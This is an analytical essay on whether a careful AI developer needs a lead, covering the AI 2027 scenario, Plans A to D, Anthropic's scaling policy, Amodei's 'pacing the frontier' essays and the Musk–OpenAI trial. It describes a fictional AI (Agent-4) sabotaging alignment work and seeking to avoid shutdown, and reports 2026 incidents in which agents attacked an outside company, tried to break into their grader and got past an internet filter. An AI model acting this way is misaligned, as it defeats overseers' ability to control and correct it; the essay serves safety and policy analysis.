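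In the AI 2027 scenario, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, close to the seven-month average lag that Epoch AI measured for real Chinese models. DeepCent has good researchers but too few chips. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2. By August, DeepCent is only two months behind, and its AI makes research ten times faster, as OpenBrain's did in June.

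The lead is now shorter in months but represents more research. Six months at 1.5 times the ordinary speed equals nine months of ordinary research, while two months at 10 to 25 times that speed equals 20 to 50 months. This fits Kokotajlo's corrected argument about leads in a gradual takeoff, because OpenBrain's new ideas now come mostly from its own secret work.

In AI 2027, the amount of research lost to a pause also grows sharply. Stopping for two months would have set OpenBrain back three months of ordinary research in early 2026, but more than eight years' worth in September 2027. By then, American officials already fear that a six-month lead could leave the country that is behind defenceless.

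### The discovery and the vote

Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training rewards success at difficult tasks much more than honesty, partly because its trainers can't always tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest. Its goals are to continue AI research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to OpenBrain.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds two warning signs. Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when the team adds random noise to it, which suggests that it had been using some of its ability to sabotage them. The team also monitors the model's internal activity and finds it thinking about deception and AI takeover when it has no reason to. Neither sign is proof, because the monitoring tools give false alarms and nobody can read Agent-4's thoughts directly.

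The team wants to stop using Agent-4 and build a more transparent AI, even if it's less capable. Others at OpenBrain point out that DeepCent is two months behind and would probably catch up. An employee leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a committee with the company to oversee it. The story then splits in two.

In the race ending, OpenBrain continues and has superintelligence by December 2027. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and investigate. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, describe the story's outcomes as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

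### How OpenBrain spends its two months

The committee first cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate. OpenBrain brings in dozens of outside researchers, who question separate copies about their earlier work and catch them in contradictory lies. It then shuts Agent-4 down and trains Safer-1, which has to reason in readable English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it can't plot without being noticed. It makes AI research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4 by then.

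By December, the two-month pause has let DeepCent catch up. But OpenBrain doesn't have Safer-2, its first aligned AI, until January 2028. The lead was a little too short for the safety work, and OpenBrain stays competitive only because the American government helps it. In November, the president forces five other American AI projects to close and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. American cyberattacks later slow DeepCent's progress by 40%.

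In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in April 2028, four months later than in the race ending. Some of its researchers still beg for more time, but they don't get it because DeepCent is too close behind.

AI 2027 makes it plausible that two months is enough for difficult alignment research, which would normally take far longer, by having AI do most of the work. If Safer-1 speeds up alignment research as much as other AI research, OpenBrain can do more than three years of ordinary work in the roughly two months between Safer-1 and Safer-2. If it speeds up alignment research only fivefold, the same work takes eight months and OpenBrain has no aligned AI until about July 2028. DeepCent already has a superhuman AI by June, so OpenBrain would have to choose between losing the race and using an AI it didn't trust.

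In AI 2027, DeepCent's AI is misaligned too, because China's leaders thought they couldn't risk slowing down. The American lead doesn't fix that, so even a successful leader depends on a bargain with a dangerous AI that somebody else built. The two countries avoid war because their AIs negotiate a treaty, in which the Chinese AI secretly betrays its government in exchange for a share of the resources in space.

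### What the authors recommend

Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the slowdown ending "is not a recommendation". They think slowing down is better than racing, but they don't endorse many of the other choices in that ending. They wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most likely, then wrote the slowdown ending by looking for the most likely way for humans to keep control from the same starting point. They consider its technical assumptions about alignment optimistic.

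The ending is also politically risky. Closing OpenBrain's competitors leaves a committee of perhaps 10 to 20 executives and officials in charge of the world's most powerful AI, and some of them think about using it to take over. AI 2027 considers it plausible that the committee would give up its power, but also that it would keep it, so aligning the AI might only decide which people rule.

### How much depends on the forecast

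AI 2027 describes AI going from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at everything over the course of 2027. It says this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. At the fastest pace, it would take about ten weeks, so a two-month lead would cover most of the takeoff. At the slowest, it would take five years, so the leader could do much more safety work, but a two-month lead would give it little power over anyone else.

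The dates predicted in AI 2027 depend heavily on AI progress continuing to accelerate. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, had measured the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. That length had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months from 2024 onward. AI 2027 projected that if the trend kept speeding up, AI might be able to do tasks by March 2027 that take a skilled person years.

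If the length of tasks AI could complete doubled every four months, it would grow from one hour in March 2025 to 64 hours in March 2027. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours. Reaching that length by March 2027 would take 11 doublings, averaging a little over two months each. AI 2027 gives reasons to expect such an acceleration, including AI's help with research, but the earlier measurements alone don't establish it.

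AI 2027 has since revised parts of its forecast. In July 2025, its forecasters said that changes to their model had made its median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. In December, they replaced a graph because they had generated its curve incorrectly. They also explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. One of them, Eli Lifland, had put his median for a superhuman coder at 2030.

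As with Aschenbrenner's forecast, a delay of a few years matters less than how sharply AI research then accelerates. But researchers could use the extra time to prepare, leaving less safety work for the end, while China could use it to make more chips and shorten the American lead.

### Plans A to D

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt sorted strategies into Plans A to D by how much political will and time there would be for safety. He, Kokotajlo and four others used these labels in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. Unlike the story in *AI 2027*, it is a recommendation.

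Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* briefly describes the plans. In Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow down. In Plan B, the United States sabotages Chinese AI development. In Plan C, the leader gives up some of its lead for safety work, and in Plan D it races at full speed. Plan S is an indefinite halt.

Only Plan C matches the usual argument for a careful leader. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen worked it out in rough notes for AI companies, which another writer summarises in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*. Greenblatt and Larsen assume that a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead and that its leaders would pause for several months despite a bias towards going ahead.

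Greenblatt and Larsen would have the company pause only once its AI is capable enough to take over both AI research and the continuing work on safety. A month of pause produces more safety research then than it would earlier, since the AI can help more. Waiting longer would bring less benefit, because the AI's work would already be limited by how quickly people could understand and check it.

During the pause, the company would make the AI more trustworthy and better at safety work, then let it make nearly all decisions about building its successors. The company would have to save some of its lead for after the handover, because the AI would need time to build those successors safely while rivals are still racing.

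After that, the AI has several ways to prevent a disaster. If it finds a way to align more powerful systems that takes few extra resources, the company can give the method to everyone. If the method takes many, competitors may refuse to use it, and the leader has to stay ahead, sabotage their work or persuade governments to regulate them. Some of these options are close to the pivotal act that MIRI once favoured, and sabotage could mean taking over the world.

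Greenblatt and Larsen write that an AI takeover is "arguably the most likely outcome" of Plan C. They recommend the plan only for a company that has no better option, and they expect real companies to do something less reasonable. Plan D is worse because the safety team can't stop the company if it keeps training stronger AI. The team might then have to do its most important research on systems more dangerous than it would have chosen.

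### When the advice changes

Suppose a responsible company is six months ahead when its AI reaches the level at which Greenblatt and Larsen would pause. Making the AI trustworthy takes four months, and the AI needs at least one month of lead after the handover. The company should pause, do the work and then hand over, because it will still have two months of lead.

If the work takes four months but the lead is only three, a rival overtakes the company a month before it finishes. If the lead is still six months but the work takes eight, the rival overtakes it two months before it finishes. In both cases, pausing and then handing over no longer works. The company can instead hand over to an AI it doesn't trust, or ask governments to stop its competitors.

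The leading company can also stop making its AI more capable and let itself be overtaken, which Greenblatt and Larsen call "self immolation". It would put everything into safety research and offer the results to whoever finishes first. Giving up its lead would also show governments that its worry was real. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that a chief executive would agree to this, or that competitors would use the research properly, but they think people may later see it as obviously the right choice. The plan is close to OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a careful rival and assist it, except that here the new leader might not be careful.

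A longer lead also changes the advice. With a 12-month lead, the company could do the same four months of work, set aside one month for the AI, and still have seven months to spare, so it could slow down earlier, before its AI is powerful enough to be so dangerous.

Greenblatt and Larsen suggest that if China is advancing mainly by stealing or copying American work, American companies might advance only as fast as China could by itself. The companies would get much more time for safety work and give up little, provided they could tell how much of China's progress was its own.

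These plans differ from earlier ones in how long a lead they assume and what the leader would do with it:

| Plan | Takeoff | Alignment | Lead | Who holds it | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's Magma, 2022 | Not specified | Difficult but perhaps feasible within two years | 6 months to 2 years | A careful company | Safety work, then AI products that help contain dangerous AI |
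| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | About a year after AGI | Solvable, but easy to get wrong in a hurry | About 2 years | The United States | A pause of about 6 months, then a deal with China |
| AI 2027's slowdown ending, 2025 | 13 months from the best coder to superintelligence | A few months' work with AI doing most of it | 2 months | One American company, with government help | Time to replace a misaligned AI |
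| Plan C, 2026 version | An intelligence explosion | May well not be solved in time | 1 to 12 months | A responsible company | A pause before AI takes over the research |
| Plan A, 2026 version | Slowed by agreement until 2040 | May need a decade of careful work | None | Nobody | Nothing, because the agreement provides the time |

### Replacing the lead with a deal

In Plan A, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the United States and China agree to prevent an intelligence explosion and check each other's compliance. Larsen told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Companies in several countries would keep improving AI, but slowly, so no company would need a lead to be careful.

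In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that a short lead could be decisive. He later recommended a plan that doesn't need one, though he still expected AI to advance extremely fast if nobody intervened. By his figures, a deal could provide ten extra years, compared with two months for the leader in his earlier story.

The deal would have to last for most of that time, and people discussing *AI 2040* disagreed about whether it could. One participant feared that researchers would discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted governments to restrict the spread of AI research. One of the plan's authors replied that restrictions would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments had such an algorithm, each could use it without the other knowing.

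Others thought ten years might not be enough. One suggested that people could be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. This participant wanted a much longer halt to allow time to first find ways to increase human intelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares had proposed. An author doubted that this could raise the intelligence of the whole population in less than 30 years, but in another reply the authors' side accepted that Plan S, the indefinite halt, "might even be better than Plan A".

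## Conditional pauses and calls to slow down together, 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic made having a lead, which Plan C takes for granted, a condition of its own promise to pause.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

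Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors and a section of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, and the July version kept both the appendix and the recommendations.

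Anthropic said that two years of experience had taught it a lot about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent. It also made the strategic argument that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" but wouldn't bring about the missing wider public deliberation, according to a news report relayed in Downes's commentary *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

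### Who would pause under the new condition

Suppose Anthropic needs four months of extra safety work and counts six months as a significant lead. If it is a year ahead, it can pause for four months and still be eight months ahead. If it starts eight months ahead, its lead drops below six months halfway through the work. It can then finish the pause only if a significant lead is required just at the start.

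If two companies are level and both have this policy, neither pauses, even if each thinks its next model is dangerous and wants the other to stop. Under the 2023 promise, both would have stopped. In Grace's game with a 50% chance of disaster, each player wanted to hold back as long as the other did. A policy of pausing only when ahead doesn't help those players, because one would have to race for a lead before it could stop.

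A follower also keeps developing its models. It can argue that stopping would protect nobody while the leader has a more dangerous model, but each month it gains on a careful leader leaves that leader one month less for safety work. OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause was written for this case and requires the follower to stop. The two promises would work well together, because a follower that dropped out would lengthen the lead the other company needs before it can pause.

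The new condition is easier to defend than the old promise if Anthropic's nearest rival is careless, but harder if that rival is about as careful as Anthropic. It also relies on Anthropic's judgement of its own lead, which rivals have reason to obscure. The newsletter Transformer headlined its report on the change "The end of voluntary pauses", but within six months OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their work.

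### How much AI was speeding up AI research

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision. The figure is only a rough guide because Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind it.

AI's share of the work also differs from the speed-up it produces. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the project would take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times faster. AI would have to do half the work to double the speed, three-quarters to quadruple it, and 90% to make it ten times faster. The effect could be larger if AI does useful work that nobody would otherwise have done, or smaller if people spend a lot of time checking AI's work or waiting for chips to run experiments.

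On this simple calculation, the August figure is far from an intelligence explosion, but the same increase in AI's share speeds up research much more when that share is already high. Going from nothing to 26% makes research about a third faster, while going from 64% to 90% makes it 3.6 times as fast. Someone could therefore think that AI had sped up research only modestly by August and still expect very little warning before a much larger jump.

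In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) made the stronger claim that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Claude's share of the work suggests that the feedback loop Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about in 2008 had at least begun, and inside large companies with close competitors, much as Christiano expected. It doesn't establish Amodei's claim by itself.

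### Agents that went beyond their instructions

The evidence on alignment was more worrying. In July, during a cybersecurity test, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and was unrelated to their task. They also tried to break into the system grading them. Amodei described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at other companies, including Anthropic.

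Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter meant to restrict its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of its flagship model, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Yudkowsky had warned that an AI able to hide most of its behaviour might show no small rebellion before a large one. The 2026 incidents count somewhat against this, because the agents misbehaved openly while people could still stop them. They also gave researchers real failures to study. But the incidents can't show whether more capable systems were behaving well only because they expected to be watched. The September incident came after OpenAI had spent weeks responding to the July one, so finding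 a problem didn't mean the company could quickly fix it.

All of this makes it hard to believe that existing methods were already enough for alignment, the scenario Anthropic had called optimistic in 2023. It doesn't show whether alignment will take one more year or twenty.

### The pauses

In August, according to Axios, OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped its external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. After the September incident, OpenAI announced that it was pausing all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

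These companies were close rivals, and neither waited for a long lead before pausing. Their pauses count against the view that competition makes any pause impossible. They fit Grace's argument that developers may hold back without a treaty when they fear what they might cause.

A two-week pause does little harm to a company's position, even in a close race. If a rival is two months behind, two weeks uses up a quarter of the lead, whereas a six-month pause would put the rival four months ahead. The pauses also followed incidents that outsiders could see. A company whose agents have just attacked someone else's computers has an obvious reason to stop. It would be much harder to stop for months over a danger that only its own safety team had noticed, as OpenBrain had to do in *AI 2027*.

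### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his essay on 12 September, after the first round of pauses. His phrase "pacing the frontier" was also the name of an open letter from July. He wanted companies to keep training their models but improve them more slowly, so that safety work could keep up. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage.

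Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. The evaluators would check that the company was following its own safety practices, examine how it trained its models and report incidents. Anthropic promised to give this access whether or not other companies did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei noted that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones in cases where they could check compliance.

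The first two steps address a case that Anthropic's February policy left unresolved, in which two companies are level with each other. If both slow down, neither falls behind, so neither needs a lead over the other to do it. Evaluators inside each company can confirm to the other that their host is keeping its word.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Sam Altman as agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and saying that OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks. He promised that OpenAI would take in evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither he nor Altman endorsed the whole plan. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry didn't need to slow down together, citing Meta's decision to delay one of its own models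 as an example of what a company could do by itself.

Zuckerberg's approach works if each company notices when its own models are dangerous and is willing to hold them back, but it doesn't protect a careful company from one that releases dangerous models. Voluntary evaluators offer only limited protection. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to Amodei's comparison of evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, because governments can punish a bank that ignores its supervisors. An evaluator could reveal that an AI company had broken its promise but couldn't make the company keep it.

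### Why slow down in 2026 and not in 2023?

Amodei thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models at the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he wrote, models had become "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what works and what goes wrong. He believed an extra year or two of alignment work before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

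In 2023, Scott Alexander reconstructed a case for OpenAI in which careful companies save their lead until safety research is more useful. Amodei was in effect saying that this time had come. Amodei's argument doesn't show that moving fast earlier was worth it, since some safety researchers Alexander knew had said they had plenty to do with the models of 2023. But someone who thinks the companies should have slowed down in 2023 has no less reason to want them to slow down in 2026.

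Amodei's "year or two" also implies a fairly definite belief that alignment is too hard to finish at the current pace but feasible with a modest delay. A lead is most valuable when alignment is about that difficult.

### How far the American lead would stretch

Amodei still argued for a lead, but he now relied on American companies' collective lead over China rather than one company's lead over another. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he acknowledged that this lead limits how much companies in democracies can slow down. If they slow down more than that, Chinese projects could move ahead.

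*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes two reasons Amodei gave for this fear. He expected Chinese projects to run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". He also expected that if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily. The first reason is hard to reconcile with the rest of Amodei's essay, which he wrote in response to American companies' failure to prevent such risks. The second doesn't depend on American companies being more careful than Chinese ones.

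In his 2024 essay, Amodei wanted a lead mainly to keep authoritarian governments from dominating everyone else. Now he also wanted to use some of it for safety work, which would leave less of it for that first purpose. Suppose Chinese companies are six and a half months behind and keep going at full speed. If American companies work at half speed, their lead lasts 13 months, and at three-quarters speed it lasts 26 months. Either way, they gain only six and a half months for safety work before Chinese companies catch up, well short of a year or two.

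To lengthen America's lead, Amodei proposed tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, action against smuggling and remote access to data centres, and better protection for model weights. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* quotes him as expecting these measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". A wider lead could provide the time he wanted, but the measures would have to take effect quickly if AI might do catastrophic damage within a year.

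The American lead might also leave more room to slow down than its size suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China was 6 to 7 months behind, but would have been 13 to 14 months behind if it hadn't followed American companies so closely. It calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. Drafting includes distillation, copying methods already shown to work, and using similar training data, all of which help less when the leader slows down.

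If China depends on drafting behind American companies as much as these figures suggest, those companies could stop for about 13 months before Chinese ones overtook them through their own efforts. Chinese companies would nearly catch up sooner by copying what the Americans had already done. The lead might therefore allow a pause of six to 13 months, and only the top of that range reaches the low end of Amodei's range. The estimate also assumes that China wouldn't respond to an American slowdown by spending more on its own research.

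ChinaTalk distinguishes slowing development from delaying releases. If American companies kept improving their models in private and released them six months later, Chinese companies would have less to copy, and the true gap between them might grow. The delay would give outsiders time to prepare for models the companies already had, but it wouldn't give safety researchers more time before the most dangerous systems existed.

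### What Amodei wanted from China

Amodei thought any agreement with China would need strong verification, or would have to be limited enough that a country couldn't gain a decisive military advantage by cheating. According to Kumari, Amodei thought the easiest agreement would be a ban on certain dangerous uses of AI, and he also considered agreements to test models for acute risks, set up a global standards body, and perhaps limit how fast AI could improve itself. He thought a broad agreement to slow AI development would be much harder, because either side might gain enormously by breaking it.

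Amodei wanted coordination with China but didn't want to depend on it. An agreement would add to whatever time for safety work the American lead provided. This is less demanding than Aschenbrenner's plan, in which China would accept a deal once it knew it couldn't win, but in both cases the United States would seek China's cooperation while trying to hold back its AI. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei was contradicting himself by asking for both.

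The two aims are compatible in principle, since Cold War rivals made agreements while competing. But China would have less reason to accept limits if it expected to fall further behind while keeping them. Bauschard shared Katzke and Futerman's worry that a growing American lead could provoke an attack, and added Taiwan as a possible target.

He also thought Amodei was inconsistent about control. In most of the essay, advanced AI may escape its makers' control, but in the passage on China it seems to do whatever the Chinese government wants. The criticism isn't quite fair, because Amodei did mention China's alignment risks. Still, if AI became powerful enough to make factories, alliances and armies unimportant, it would be strange to assume that the United States would control it just by building it first.

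### From promises to waiting periods

On 30 November, the day OpenAI called for shared safety standards, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In it, he explained why he still wanted Anthropic to be among the leaders. He hoped it could set an example that other companies would copy to attract staff and customers, which he called a "Race to the Top". He denied that this meant building safe AI before someone else built unsafe AI. He thought the leading company had the most influence, but admitted that a company that gets ahead also speeds up the whole field.

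He now wanted legislation. He proposed risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, as well as giving governments the power to block the release or even the internal use of a dangerous model. That power would meet much of Karpf's objection. He also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

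A waiting period directly slows the feedback loop. In Christiano's example, where the doubling times of AI progress keep halving from 12 months, any number of doublings fits within two years. If each doubling depends on using the newest model and the company has to wait 75 days between doublings, ten doublings take almost four years. The rule makes little difference while each doubling takes a year, but a large difference once a doubling would otherwise take a month.

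The effect on the next few milestones would be smaller, partly because companies could keep doing research with the previous model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the delays with the AI Futures Project's model:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
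| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and he generously assumed that the longer rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Anthropic had agreed to try the 14-day version. It had also delayed a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training a model, by six weeks. Lifland calculated that this delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continued, though he thought the true effect might be slightly larger.

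Even the longer waiting period would fit within a lead of six or seven months, so the United States could adopt it without China and probably still be ahead when AI took over most office work. This makes the proposal much easier to carry out than a treaty but limits how much time it can provide.

### The remaining disagreement

Lifland thought it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. He doubted that researchers were only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI doing some of the work. Since the American lead was much shorter than the slowdown he thought necessary, he wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

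Lifland and Amodei both expected AI to speed up its own development, and both wanted to slow that development down. They disagreed mainly about how long the safety work would take, and so about whether the American lead could provide enough time. Lifland still wanted to use the lead if China was determined to race no matter what the United States offered. In that case, he wanted American companies to go as slowly as they could without losing the race, while the United States tried to slow China down.

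Amodei still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believed that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits would be great, and that people could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that people could not build it safely. Unlike the February policy, this promise does not mention a lead, but it does not apply if Anthropic merely needs more time to make AI safe.

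Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found no explanation of how Amodei would learn that he was wrong. He also reported that companies were giving evaluators some access but less than promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined. In that case, Amodei's worry about authoritarian states would no longer apply, and his objection to a pause would rest on the benefits of AI and his confidence that people can build it safely.

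## Did the arguments follow beliefs about risk or the interests of those who made them?

Mowshowitz asked how Amodei would ever learn that he was wrong. The question applies to anyone who argues for a careful leader while trying to become one. The belief that careful companies should build AI helps an AI company attract staff and investors, and lets its founders carry on with a clear conscience. The founders can reply that they held this belief before they started the company, and started it for that reason.

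### What each explanation predicts

If beliefs about risk drove the arguments, people who change their minds about takeoff or alignment should often change their minds about who should lead. For example, someone who comes to think alignment will take ten years has little reason to want a six-month lead. People should also sometimes act on such beliefs against their own interests, such as by delaying a product or giving up a job.

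If interests drove the arguments, we would expect people to keep the same conclusion while changing their reasons for it. A company might say it has to lead because of Google, and later because of China. Its founder might also change his mind about who should lead when he moves to another company, even though he fears AI as much as before.

Selection could produce a similar pattern even if everyone were sincere. People who think a careful company should lead are more likely to start or join one, and those who change their minds are more likely to leave. The company's position would then stay the same because those who came to disagree with it had left.

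| Speaker | Stated speed | Stated difficulty of alignment | Preferred leader | Speaker's interest | Did the conclusion move with the beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2008–2025 | Fast throughout | Very hard, then beyond people of present intelligence | Itself, then another careful project, then nobody | Donations and its own research | Yes |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Fast or moderate more likely than slow | Probably only one chance | A collaboration | Academic standing | Only one position to judge |
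| Musk, 2015–2026 | Smarter than any human within about a year, by 2026 | Extreme concern, but no estimate | OpenAI, then Tesla, then xAI | Owns a competitor | No, the leader changed while the fears stayed |
| OpenAI, 2015–2026 | Uncertain, then slow at first and quick at the end | Solvable in broad terms within three years, in 2018 | Itself, or a careful rival that came close first | Investment, staff and customers | On openness, partly; on staying at the front, no |
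| Anthropic, 2023–2026 | Possibly very swift, then already speeding up | Unknown, then much safer with an extra year or two | Careful companies, including itself, in democracies | Investment, staff and customers | On pace, yes; on staying at the front, no |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Ten years of progress in about one | Solvable, but easy to get wrong in a hurry | The United States | Runs an AGI investment firm | Only one position to judge |
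| DeepSeek, 2025 | No stated view | No estimate | Nobody, since it favoured open models | Users and reputation | Only one position to judge |
| Trump administration, 2025–2026 | No stated view | A research problem | The United States | Economic and military power | It rested on neither belief |
| AI Futures Project, 2025–2026 | About a year if nobody intervenes | May need a decade | Nobody, if the United States and China agree | An audience for its forecasts | No clear change to judge |

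Only MIRI, Musk, OpenAI and Anthropic took positions on both the danger of AI and the idea of a single leader for long enough to help answer this question. Of the four, MIRI best fits the view that arguments followed beliefs about risk. It gave up its founding purpose and said its latest research push had largely failed, a painful admission for a research institute to make to its donors. But it had no customers or shareholders to disappoint, so changing its mind was easier than it would be for a company.

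Musk's positions are the hardest to explain by beliefs about risk. ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports him telling a court that he had long had "extreme concerns" about AI. During that time he went from funding OpenAI to planning AI research at Tesla to founding xAI. He formed xAI on 9 March 2023, and 13 days later he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI (2024) complained that it was the only company with a model at that level, so only OpenAI would have had to stop. Musk may sincerely have thought that nobody else could be trusted, but that belief about people doesn't depend on how fast takeoff would be or how hard alignment would be.

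OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to classify. OpenAI became less open and Anthropic came to favour a slower pace, but both kept trying to be at the front, which their revenue depends on. Anthropic's change is better evidence of sincerity than OpenAI's, because slowing down delays a company's products, while keeping research private protects them.

### What the trial documents show

In 2024, Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman for abandoning the company's non-profit mission. The trial in Oakland in spring 2026 made many of their private messages public.

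From late 2018, money and rivals come up repeatedly in the messages. In December 2018, Musk gave OpenAI a 0% chance of being relevant next to DeepMind and Google without a dramatic change, and told its leaders to raise billions of dollars a year or give up. In October 2020, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), Altman wrote that OpenAI couldn't "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars". Someone who sincerely wanted a careful company to lead would also have needed billions, so these messages don't show that safety was an excuse.

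An email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, quoted from the trial record by Willison (2026), is more revealing. Altman wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before the start-up Stability or someone else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". He was considering an open release as a way to have fewer competitors, although OpenAI's founders had hoped in 2015 that many AIs would keep a bad one in check.

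In the quoted passage of this email, Altman gives no safety reason for wanting new developers to struggle for money, and he had no need to hide one from his own board. A person worried about a race might want the same thing, though, because fewer teams usually means less danger in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues.

Other documents suggest money wasn't Altman's main aim. PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* quotes an August 2018 email in which Altman told Musk that he didn't plan to take any equity in OpenAI's new for-profit arm, because he liked the idea of being "completely unconflicted". He added that he might want some if OpenAI turned out to be building something valuable that wasn't AGI. At the trial, Musk's lawyers brought up OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman had a stake, including the chip start-up Cerebras and the fusion company Helion,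 according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Declining equity also isn't evidence about whether he wanted influence, which a founder can value more than money.

Motives were also mixed before 2018. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman admitted to Musk and Altman that they had let the prospect of financial returns drive their decisions. A private note from August 2017, which PC Gamer thinks Brockman wrote, includes the question "What will take me to $1B?"

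OpenAI's need for money also brought in partners with their own interests. Fortune (2024) describes a 2019 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he feared Microsoft was falling far behind in AI. The exchange helped start Microsoft's investment. When Musk complained in 2022 about OpenAI's $20 billion valuation, Altman agreed that it "feels bad" but said he had seen no alternative. He pointed out that OpenAI's board could cancel all the equity if safety required it. Doing so would wipe out the investors whose money had put OpenAI in the lead.

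The trial didn't settle whether OpenAI's leaders had been sincere. On 18 May, after two hours, the jury decided that Musk had sued too late, and it didn't rule on the merits of his complaint (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). Musk said he would appeal (International Business Times, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*). There is also reason for some caution about the documents, because OpenAI and Musk each chose emails that helped their own side.

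### OpenAI's mission statement

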